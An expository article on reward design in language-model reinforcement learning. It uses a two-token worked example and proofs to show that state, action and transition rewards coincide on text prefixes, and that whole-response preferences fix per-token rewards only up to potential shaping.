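# Token-level and sequence-level rewards for language models, and why state, action and transition rewards coincide

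## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, and the probability of each new token depends on the prompt and on everything generated so far. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, a scoring procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is usually a *sequence-level reward*, meaning that it applies to the whole response. But the algorithm adjusts the model by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. A *per-token reward* (also called a dense or token-level reward) scores each token at its position in the response.

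The relationship between token-level and sequence-level rewards depends on two features of text. First, the text so far records every earlier choice, unlike a chess position, which can arise from many different games. Second, the chosen token fully determines the next text, whereas a robot that steps forward may slip. Under these conditions, rewards on situations, on choices and on changes of situation coincide, but human judgments of whole responses do not determine how credit should be divided among tokens. Both results require some vocabulary from the theory of decision processes.

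### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning problems as *Markov decision processes*. At each step, an agent in some *state* takes an *action* and receives a reward, and a *transition* rule, which may involve chance, produces the next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action turns the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition is the physics of how the room warms and cools, which the thermostat influences but does not control.

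A *trajectory* is one run of states and actions, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. Many applications use a discount factor below 1 to give later rewards less weight, but language-model training usually sets the factor to 1, so all rewards count equally. A *terminal state* ends the trajectory, and no reward follows it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition and applies it to text as follows.

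| Decision process | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The *prefix*: the prompt plus all tokens generated so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | Appending the token to the prefix |
| Policy | The model's distribution over next tokens, given the prefix |
| Terminal state | A prefix that ends in the end-of-sequence token or has reached the length limit |
| Trajectory | One prompt with one complete response |
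| Return | The *response total*: the sum of the per-token rewards along the response |

In the *token-level decision process*, the state at position $t$ is $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The action is the token $a_t = y_t$, and the next state is $s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t})$. This notation follows Han and Hu (2026), who assume in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that every response eventually ends, which a maximum length guarantees in practice.

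Papers define the terminal state differently. Han and Hu send every finished response to a single absorbing state with zero reward, while *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the finished text itself as the terminal state. The choice doesn't matter when rewards attach to actions, but a reward that depends on the state just entered can distinguish one finished response from another only if the finished text is the terminal state, so that convention is the better choice here.

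Nothing in the transition is random. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, all the chance in this process lies in the policy. In a general decision process the probability of a trajectory is a product of two sorts of factor, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. For text the transition factors all equal 1 and drop out, leaving

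$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is a sum with one term per token.

### The whole response as one action

Another way to model text generation is as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with a single step. The agent sees a context, takes one action, and receives one reward, and then the episode ends. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the entire response. Lambert's account of training from human feedback uses this model because a completion does not determine the next prompt. *SPPO* (2026) applies it to long chains of reasoning, where the only value left to estimate is the probability that the model solves the problem in the prompt.

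The drawback of treating text generation as a bandit problem is the enormous set of actions. In one of the earliest experiments of this kind, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens generate continuations of 24 tokens. That task has 50,257 actions at each of 24 steps when treated as a token-level process, but $50{,}257^{24}$ actions, or roughly $10^{113}$, at a single step when treated as a bandit.

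Despite this, the two set-ups define the same objective. Let the token-level process pay nothing until the last token and then pay the response's score $R(x,y)$. The return of every trajectory is then $R(x,y)$, and since both views give each response the same probability, the expected return is the same too:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Any disagreement between the views has to be about algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, estimates how much reward the policy will still collect from each prefix and uses that estimate to adjust each token's probability. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this approach is unnecessary because intermediate tokens earn no true reward of their own. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that raises or lowers the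 probability of the entire response according to its score. One version of REINFORCE compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. It consistently outperformed PPO on dialogue and summarization data with models from the Llama and Pythia families. A simplified method that still used partial responses also beat PPO, by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate, so treating the response as one action may not be the reason for the improvement. The experiments do show that a method can ignore partial responses and still do well on tasks like these.

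### From comparisons to a single score

When only human judgment can tell a good response from a bad one, the standard pipeline for producing a score begins with people comparing responses. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and synthetic tests suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Their labelers picked the best of four responses. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking of $K$ responses gave $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or between 6 and 36.

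To turn pairs into numbers, developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference in reward is thus the log odds that a judge prefers one response to the other. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2 means about 88 percent. Disagreement enters the model as chance. There is plenty of it in practice: the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time.

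A *reward model* is a network that learns these rewards. Developers commonly take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, which they often read off at the end-of-sequence token. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every response's score therefore changes nothing, even if the constant varies by prompt. The InstructGPT team accordingly shifted the scores so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. The loss includes no scores for parts of a response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, starts from the same comparison of whole responses.

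When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests, developers can skip the reward model and use the result of the check as the score. Lambert describes such verifiable rewards as the newest branch of post-training, with preference learning now one component alongside it. The reward still has the same form. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome-reward case, in which every token before the last earns zero, so the rewards from any token to the end add up to the final score. Every token in a correct solution therefore has the same reward still to come, whether it is part of the decisive step or just punctuation.

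### The penalty and the reward at each token

A learned score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint can drift into text where the score means little. The usual remedy is to penalize departures from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The training objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

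The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Ziegler and colleagues included it to keep the policy near the text on which the reward model is valid and to preserve variety in the output. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since labelers judged style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

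Maximizing this objective is the same as maximizing the expected value of a modified score, $r(x,y) - \beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. Because both probabilities are products over tokens, the log ratio is a sum over tokens, and the penalty splits without any approximation. The learned score does not split, so implementations pay it at the end. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the resulting reward for the token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens:

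$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} & t < T,\\[2ex] r(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} & t = T.\end{cases}$$

Rafailov and colleagues write the same quantity differently. Their token reward contains only $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the remaining $-\beta\log\pi$ comes from a separate bonus for randomness in the policy.

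The reward that PPO receives is already dense, because nearly every token gets a nonzero number. But the dense part measures only how far the policy has moved from its reference, and it changes whenever the policy does. All the information about what the labelers liked is in the one number at the end. The InstructGPT paper describes its training environment as a bandit and, a few lines later, adds a penalty at each token. Rafailov and colleagues regard this mixture as something of a contradiction, since developers learn the reward as if the response were one action and then optimize it token by token.

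### A two-token example

A small example illustrates the remaining questions. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and there is one prompt, to which every response is exactly two tokens long. The second token always completes the response, so no end-of-sequence token is needed. The sequence-level rewards are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, 1 for BA and 1 for BB. The reference policy is uniform, so it gives each token probability ½ at every step, and $\beta = 1$. The possible texts form a tree of seven prefixes.

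| Prefix | Next prefixes | Probability under the reference policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | A, B | 1 | – |
| A | AA, AB | ½ | – |
| B | BA, BB | ½ | – |
| AA | none (terminal) | ¼ | 2 |
| AB | none (terminal) | ¼ | 0 |
| BA | none (terminal) | ¼ | 1 |
| BB | none (terminal) | ¼ | 1 |

If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer AA to AB about 88 percent of the time and AA to either BA or BB about 73 percent of the time. They are evenly split between BA and BB.

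Suppose a policy gives A probability 0.8 at both steps. When it produces AA, each token incurs a penalty of $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. The first token's reward is −0.47, the second's is 2 − 0.47 = 1.53, and the total is 1.06. When it produces AB, the second token's reward is $0 - \log(0.2/0.5) \approx +0.92$, because the policy gives B less probability there than the reference does. The penalty term can therefore raise a single token's reward, but its average contribution over the policy's own choices is never positive. The first A receives −0.47 in both responses because its reward reflects only the policy's drift from the reference, not the later score.

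How much each token contributes to the score of 2 for AA depends on the policy that chooses the second token. If the reference policy chooses it, starting with A leads to an average score of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and starting with B also leads to 1. The first token then makes no difference, and the second A gets all the credit. If the policy always follows A with another A, starting with A leads to a score of 2 and starting with B leads to only 1, so the first A is worth one point more than B.

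The other question is whether preference data could determine the per-token reward. With enough comparisons, a developer could recover all four scores, up to a shared constant. Those scores fit a per-token reward that assigns 0 to the first token and the full score to the second. They fit equally well a reward that assigns 1 to either first token and then 1, −1, 0 and 0 to the second tokens of AA, AB, BA and BB. Both rewards give every response the same total, so the example will have to show whether any further comparison of whole responses could distinguish them.

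## Why state, state-action and transition rewards coincide on text prefixes

Both rewards at the end of the two-token example assign a number to a token given the prefix before it. A developer could instead assign the number to the prefix that the token produces, or to the step from one prefix to the next. In most environments these are different kinds of reward function, and some can express preferences that others cannot, but for text they are the same function written in three ways.

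### Three kinds of reward

Suppose a robot moves between two floor tiles, Left and Right, by stepping or jumping. A jump always takes it to the other tile. A step takes it there with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot slips and stays where it is. The owner wants as many crossings as possible without wasted energy, so the robot gets 1 point for each crossing and loses 0.4 points for each jump.

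A *transition reward* $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the state, the action and the next state. It can match the owner's wishes exactly by giving 0.6 for a jump, 1 for a successful step and 0 for a slip.

A *state-action reward* $R(s,a)$ does not depend on what happens after the action. It can penalize jumping, but it must give a step the same reward whether or not the robot slips. The best it can do is assign the average over these outcomes, 0.8.

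A *state reward* $R(s)$ depends on one state only. It can be higher on Right than on Left, but it gives the same reward to a robot that stepped onto Right, one that jumped onto it and one that slipped and stayed there, because all three are on the same tile.

For some purposes the average is enough. A return is a sum, so if two transition rewards have the same average for every state and action, every policy has the same expected return under both. The owner could pay 0 for a successful step and 4 for a slip. The average for stepping would still be 0.8, and stepping would still beat jumping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change *S'-redistribution*. It is any change to a transition reward that preserves

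$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')\big]$$

for each state $s$ and action $a$, where the average runs over the possible next states. They prove that the Q-function, which gives the expected return after each action in each state, determines a reward only up to S'-redistribution. Nobody can recover the difference between the two payment schemes from the robot's best policy, because that policy follows from the Q-function.

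The difference matters when the environment changes. If someone waxes the floor so that a step works only half the time, the original scheme gives an average reward of 0.5 for stepping and 0.6 for jumping, so the robot should jump. The scheme that rewards slips now gives an average of 2 for stepping, so a robot trained on it would keep stepping and falling short. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, an S'-redistribution of the true reward can be chosen to give any average reward in the new environment.

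### The proof for text

Let $T(s,a)$ be the prefix $s$ with the token $a$ appended. The proof has two steps, which use different properties of text.

**Transitions are deterministic.** After token $a$ in prefix $s$, the next prefix is always $T(s,a)$. A transition reward may also list values for other next prefixes, but those transitions never happen. So define

$$r(s,a) = R\big(s,a,T(s,a)\big).$$

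This state-action reward agrees with $R$ on every transition that can occur. S'-redistribution also becomes trivial, because it must preserve the average reward over next prefixes, and with only one possible next prefix, that average is the reward for that prefix. It can therefore change only the rewards for impossible transitions.

Even when transitions are deterministic, state rewards can express less than state-action rewards. If the robot's floor were dry and steps never failed, a state-action reward could express the owner's wishes. But stepping and jumping would still lead to the same tile, so a reward for reaching that tile could not penalize the jump without also penalizing the step.

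**Each prefix has one parent and one last token.** Deleting the last token of a prefix $s'$ gives the only prefix it could have come from, and the deleted token is the only action that could have produced it. (The prompt alone has no parent, but no action leads to it either.) The pair $(s,a)$ can therefore be read off $s'$. Define an *arrival-state reward*, which depends only on the state just entered, by

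$$\rho(s') = r\big(\text{parent}(s'),\, \text{last token}(s')\big).$$

Then at every position in every response,

$$\rho(s_{t+1}) = r(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Conversely, any state reward $\rho$ defines a state-action reward $r(s,a)=\rho(T(s,a))$. The three forms agree on the reward for each token, which is stronger than agreeing on the total for each response.

The two-token example has six pairs of a prefix and a next token, and six prefixes that adding a token can produce. The table gives three of the example's per-token rewards as arrival-state rewards. The first gives the whole score at the second token. The second gives one point for either first token and subtracts it from the second token's reward. The third is the penalty for departing from the uniform reference policy, calculated for the policy that chooses A with probability 0.8 at both steps.

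| Prefix entered | Choice that leads there | Whole score at the end | One point paid early | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A after the prompt | 0 | 1 | −0.47 |
| B | B after the prompt | 0 | 1 | +0.92 |
| AA | A after A | 2 | 1 | −0.47 |
| AB | B after A | 0 | −1 | +0.92 |
| BA | A after B | 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| BB | B after B | 1 | 0 | +0.92 |

The penalty term can be written as a state reward, even though its formula contains the probability of an action (the next token) given a prefix. The prefix AB contains both the token B and the prefix A in which the policy chose it, so AB specifies which probability to use.

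The second step would work without the first. If a robot's state is a complete log of every tile it has occupied and every action it has taken, the newest entry shows whether it stepped or jumped and whether it slipped, so an arrival-state reward could express any transition reward. A state-action reward still couldn't, because whether the robot slips is determined only after it chooses an action. Skalse and colleagues note that the choice of reward form is usually a formality when specifying a task, since the designer can add auxiliary states that hold the missing information. Text prefixes don't need these additions because they already record every token.

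The proof depends on what counts as a state. A state must include the token sequence, because the same string of characters can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and then the string alone would not determine the last token. The state must also mark the boundary between prompt and response, so that the same tokens with a longer prompt count as a different state. Finished responses must remain distinct, which is why the terminal state is the finished text.

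The three forms can express the same rewards, but they can require different amounts of compute. A network for state-action rewards can read a prefix once and output a reward for every token in the vocabulary. A network that reads only the prefix just entered must run once for each candidate token, so comparing all possible next tokens would take 50,257 runs with the vocabulary that Ziegler and colleagues used.

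### The current prefix or the next one

Many papers write a state reward as $r(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state in which the agent chooses its action. A terminal state normally receives no reward, so under this convention the last reward in a text response is for the prefix before the final token. In the two-token example, AA and AB would both receive the reward for the prompt plus the reward for A, so they could not have scores of 2 and 0.

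The remedy is to pay for the finished text too. For a response of $T$ tokens, whose finished text is $s_{T+1}$, the total is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1} r(s_t) = r(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_{t+1}).$$

The sum on the right is the return of an arrival-state reward. The extra term $r(s_1)$ is the reward for the prompt alone. It is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. With a discount factor, moving each reward one step earlier would also multiply it by a constant.

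A current-state reward does differ at individual positions, because it gives every candidate token at a given prefix the same value and reflects the choice of token only one step later. Anyone who plots rewards over the tokens of a response and assumes the wrong convention will therefore attribute each reward to the neighbouring token.

### Why robotics restricts rewards to states

In robotics, the form of the reward can determine whether training works. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations of skilled behaviour, often so that an agent can later train on that reward in a different environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) examines when such a reward still works in a changed environment, and argues for rewards that depend only on states.

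Their starting point is *potential shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never alters the optimal policy. With $\gamma=1$ the reason is easy to see: along a trajectory, each $\Phi$ that one step adds, the next step subtracts, and only the values at the two ends remain. An algorithm that sees only optimal behaviour therefore can't separate the true reward from its shaped versions.

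A shaped reward is harmless while the transition rule stays the same. But if the environment is deterministic and the algorithm stores the shaped reward as a function of state and action, the stored reward includes $\Phi(T(s,a))$, the potential of the state the action led to under the original rule. If the rule changes and the action leads elsewhere, the added terms no longer cancel.

Fu and colleagues show this with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both lead back to S. The true reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B, so the best policy is to always go through A. Shaping this reward with the potentials $\Phi(S)=0$, $\Phi(A)=1$ and $\Phi(B)=-1$, without discounting, gives +1 for action a in S, −1 for action b in S, and 0 for returning. The best policy is unchanged. But if the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b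 leads to A, the shaped reward is still +1 for action a. An agent that maximizes it always goes through B and gets a true reward of −1 each time. The original reward depends only on the state, so it still gives the right policy after the swap.

A learned reward is *disentangled* for a set of transition rules if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every rule in the set. Two theorems connect this property with state rewards, assuming that the true reward depends only on the current state. Theorem 5.1 shows that if a learned state reward produces the optimal policy in the training environment, and that environment satisfies a condition called *decomposability*, then the learned reward is disentangled for all transition rules. Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that a reward that is disentangled for all transition rules must depend only on the state.

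The proof of Theorem 5.1 shows where the further condition comes in. Let the learned reward be $r(s)+\varphi(s)$. If it gives the same optimal policy as $r$, there is some function $f$ such that

$$\varphi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')] - f(s)$$

for *every* action in $s$. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. In a deterministic environment, this forces all the states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step to have the same value of $f$. If chains of such equalities connect every state to every other, $f$ is constant, $\varphi$ is constant, and the learned reward equals the true one apart from an added constant.

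Fu and colleagues built *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) on this argument. AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the learner's. The classifier contains a score of the form $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is the reward they keep for later use and $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping. Without this split, the score converges to the log probability of the expert's action, and training on it mostly teaches an agent to copy the expert.

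The test of the method was to learn a reward in one environment and train a new policy on it in another. In the first task, a point moves through a maze whose wall shifts to the other side. In the second task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run and then has two legs disabled and shrunk. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Reward used in the new environment | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two legs disabled |
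|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state reward performed almost as well as the true reward. With the ant, it got the robot crawling forward but scored less than half as much as the true reward, while the state-action reward didn't get the robot moving at all. Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself, since an older method that evaluated whole trajectories scored about −40 or worse on both tasks with either form of reward.

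Later evidence supports the direction of the result better than its size. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported a separate run of AIRL in which the state reward scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.51 with the ant, against −19.28 and 46.12 for the state-action reward. The state reward scored higher again, but the state-action reward did much better than before. *f-IRL* (2020) could not match the published AIRL performance on the ant and used the original figures in its comparison. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) report the same 130.3 for AIRL, so their table is weak evidence of an independent replication. Their method, also with a state reward, scored 187.69, against 320.15 for the true reward.

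Restricting the reward to states can lower imitation scores when the environment stays the same. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state reward and 1,839.8 with a state-action reward, although the gap was much smaller on their other three tasks. Zeng and colleagues recommend state rewards for transfer and state-action rewards for imitating an expert. In their own imitation tests, the state-action version scored higher on three of five tasks but lower on the other two, including Half-Cheetah.

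### The decomposability condition on a prefix tree

On text, the same restriction would require the reward to depend only on the prefix. This probably won't rule out shaped rewards, because the proof above shows that every state-action reward on text is also an arrival-state reward. The precise reason follows from Fu and colleagues' condition.

Under their definition, two states are *1-step linked* if some state can reach both of them in one step with positive probability. Two states are linked if a chain of 1-step links joins them, and an environment is decomposable if every state is linked with every other. Many physical environments are decomposable. For example, a robot that can stand still can reach both its current position and the neighbouring ones in one step, so neighbouring positions are 1-step linked, and chains of these links connect every position in the room.

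The following derivation applies that definition to text, which Fu and colleagues do not discuss. On a prefix tree, a prefix can reach $s_1$ and $s_2$ in one step only if it is the parent of both. Each prefix has at most one parent, so two different prefixes are linked exactly when they share a parent. Every prefix in a chain therefore has the same parent, so chains connect only prefixes that are already linked directly. The seven prefixes of the two-token example fall into four groups: the prompt alone, {A, B}, {AA, AB} and {BA, BB}. No chain connects one group to another, so the condition fails. It fails for every prompt, because the prompt has no parent and so is not linked with any other prefix.

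The failure leaves all the shaping in place. Take any potential $\Phi$ on prefixes and add it to an arrival-state reward without discounting:

$$\rho'(s') = \rho(s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi\big(\text{parent}(s')\big).$$

The prefix $s'$ determines its parent, so the new reward still depends only on the prefix entered. In the table of arrival-state rewards above, the column that gives one point early is the whole-score column shaped with $\Phi(A)=\Phi(B)=1$ and $\Phi=0$ elsewhere. Both columns are state rewards, so allowing only state rewards doesn't rule out either one. Skalse and colleagues point out that deterministic environments with state-action rewards permit every potential shaping, because the action already determines the next state. On text, state rewards also permit every potential shaping.

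Switching to Fu and colleagues' convention, which rewards the current state, moves the shaping by one position but removes none of it. Their proof then requires $f$ to be equal for prefixes with the same parent, so $f$ can be any function of the parent. AIRL's split between $g$ and $h$ fails for the same reason. Because $s'$ reveals $s$, the term $h(s')$ could absorb anything in $g(s)$, if $h$ also covers the finished text. How many numbers this leaves undetermined is part of the analysis of preference comparisons.

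### Later corrections to the condition

The decomposability condition has problems outside text too. The proof of Theorem 5.1 treats $f$ as equal at all states reachable from $s$, but when transitions are random, only the *averages* of $f$ over next states have to agree across actions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three states. Two are absorbing, and the third moves to each of the three with probability ⅓. The third state can reach all of them, so every pair is linked, but $f$ doesn't have to be constant. It can be 0 and 1 at the absorbing states and ½ at the third, where the average over next states is also ½.

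They replace the condition with one on the rank of a matrix, meaning its number of independent rows. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and let $|\mathcal S|$ be the number of states. The new condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I) = |\mathcal S|-1.$$

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient as the discount factor approaches 1, and show that it holds with high probability for large random transition matrices. That second result has little bearing on text, because a prefix leads only to its own one-token extensions and the process never returns to an earlier prefix.

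If the four finished responses in the two-token tree are absorbing states, their rows in $P-I$ are all zeros. The matrix then has rank 3, but the condition requires rank 6.

A small change to the tree makes the condition hold without removing the ambiguity. Each finished response keeps its own state and reward, then moves to a shared end state with zero reward. Of the eight states, only the end state has a row of zeros. The other seven rows are independent, so the rank is 7, as required. But the whole-score column and the column that gives one point early still give every response the same total, so they have the same optimal policies even though they differ by more than a constant. The rank condition therefore can't be sufficient in general. The gap seems to lie in the published proof, which writes the difference between the two rewards as $b=(\gamma P-I)f$ and then solves for $f$ with $b$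 set to zero, although $b$ is what the proof has to determine.

In ordinary text generation, this ambiguity cannot mislead a policy the way the swapped actions misled the agent in the three-state example. Appending token $a$ to prefix $s$ always gives the same next prefix, so the transition rule never changes and the potentials always cancel. This guarantee no longer holds when a tool adds unpredictable text or the system shortens the context.

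## What comparisons of whole responses reveal about per-token rewards

Potential shaping moves reward between tokens but changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so people who compare finished responses can't detect it. Conversely, for text, if two per-token rewards predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of finished responses, one is a shaped version of the other. Such comparisons therefore determine the differences between the responses' totals, but not how each total is divided among tokens.

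### The identification theorem

Let $r$ and $r'$ be two per-token rewards for the same prompt $x$, and let $G_r(y)$ be the undiscounted sum of $r$ over the tokens of the complete response $y$. The theorem is that the following two conditions are equivalent.

1. There is a constant $c$ such that $G_{r'}(y) = G_r(y) + c$ for every complete response $y$.
2. There is a potential $\Phi$, equal to zero at every finished response, such that for every unfinished prefix $s$ and token $a$,

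$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

A Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' totals, so condition 1 holds exactly when both rewards give the same probability for every pair of responses.

To get from condition 2 to condition 1, add up the shaping terms along a response of $T$ tokens. The intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(x).$$

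Every total changes by $-\Phi(x)$, so $c = -\Phi(x)$.

The other direction uses the fact that only one path leads from the prompt to any prefix. Let $D(s)$ be the sum of $r'-r$ over the tokens on the path to $s$, with $D(x)=0$. Appending token $a$ adds one more term to the sum, so

$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = D(T(s,a)) - D(s).$$

At a finished response, $D$ is the difference between the two totals, which equals $c$ by assumption. Let $\Phi(s) = D(s) - c$. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect the differences, and $\Phi$ is zero at every finished response, as condition 2 requires.

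Only that last step uses the assumption about totals. On a prefix tree, the difference between any two rewards at each token equals the change in some function $D$ from one prefix to the next. Without the requirement that $\Phi$ be zero at finished responses, every reward would therefore count as a shaped version of every other. In the two-token example, a "potential" of −3 at AA and zero elsewhere would lower AA's total from 2 to −1, making the best response the worst.

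### Every division of the total fits the same comparisons

It follows that every per-token reward is equivalent to one that is zero until the last token. Let $C(s)$ be the total reward that $r$ assigns to the response's tokens up to $s$, and choose $\Phi(s) = -C(s)$ at unfinished prefixes. The shaped reward is then zero for every token except the last, which receives the total for the whole response. A single final reward can therefore represent any preference among finished responses that a dense reward can.

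The same construction works in reverse. A developer can assign any rewards to the tokens before the last one, as long as the last token's reward corrects the total. A reward that gave 100 points for every comma would fit the comparisons perfectly if the last token's reward subtracted those points.

The two-token example has six token rewards. Comparisons determine the totals of its four responses up to a shared constant, which fixes three of the six degrees of freedom. The other three are the potentials of the unfinished prefixes (the prompt, A and B). The prompt's potential sets the shared constant. Changing A's potential moves reward between A and the two tokens that can follow it, and changing B's potential does the same for B.

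In general, with $n$ unfinished prefixes and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $nV$ token rewards. Comparisons identify $n(V-1)$ numbers and leave $n$ free, or one in every $V$. For the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, one number in 50,257 is free. This fraction is misleadingly small because nearly all the token rewards in such a large tree belong to final tokens. Along any single continuation, the comparisons do not constrain the rewards of the first 23 tokens.

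Two dense rewards for the example show how much can depend on the free numbers.

| Prefix entered | Worst-case reward | Best-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| AA | 2 | 0 |
| AB | 0 | −2 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards give the four responses totals of 2, 0, 1 and 1, and they differ by a potential of 2 at A. The worst-case reward scores each first token by the worst response it can lead to, so B scores one point higher than A. The best-case reward uses the best response, so A scores one point higher than B. Which first token is better depends on how the response will continue, and comparisons of finished responses don't provide that information.

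An algorithm that optimizes the whole response will find AA under either reward. One that maximizes only the next token's reward will start with B under the worst-case reward and with A under the best-case reward. Colouring the tokens of AA by their reward will highlight the second token under the worst-case reward and the first under the best-case reward.

### Shaping and identifiability in other environments

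Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. The name refers to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points depends on the points, not the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) made the analogy exact by treating states as the nodes of a graph and rewards as functions on its edges. The shaping term is then the gradient of the potential, and the return corresponds to a line integral.

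The 1999 paper also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only term that can be added to any reward without changing the optimal policies, whatever the transition rule. Text has only one transition rule, so that result doesn't settle the matter for text. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds when the transition rule has much less freedom to vary, as long as the agent has different actions for reaching different next states. Text meets this condition, because different next prefixes always come from different tokens.

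Their theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 and trajectories that never end, but for text a short argument gives the same conclusion. Suppose an added term raises the total of response $y_1$ by $d$ more than it raises the total of $y_2$, with $d > 0$. Take a reward under which $y_2$ totals $d/2$ more than $y_1$, and both total far more than every other response. Adding the term changes the best response from $y_2$ to $y_1$. A term that never changes the best response, whatever the reward, must therefore change all totals equally, so by the identification theorem it is potential shaping.

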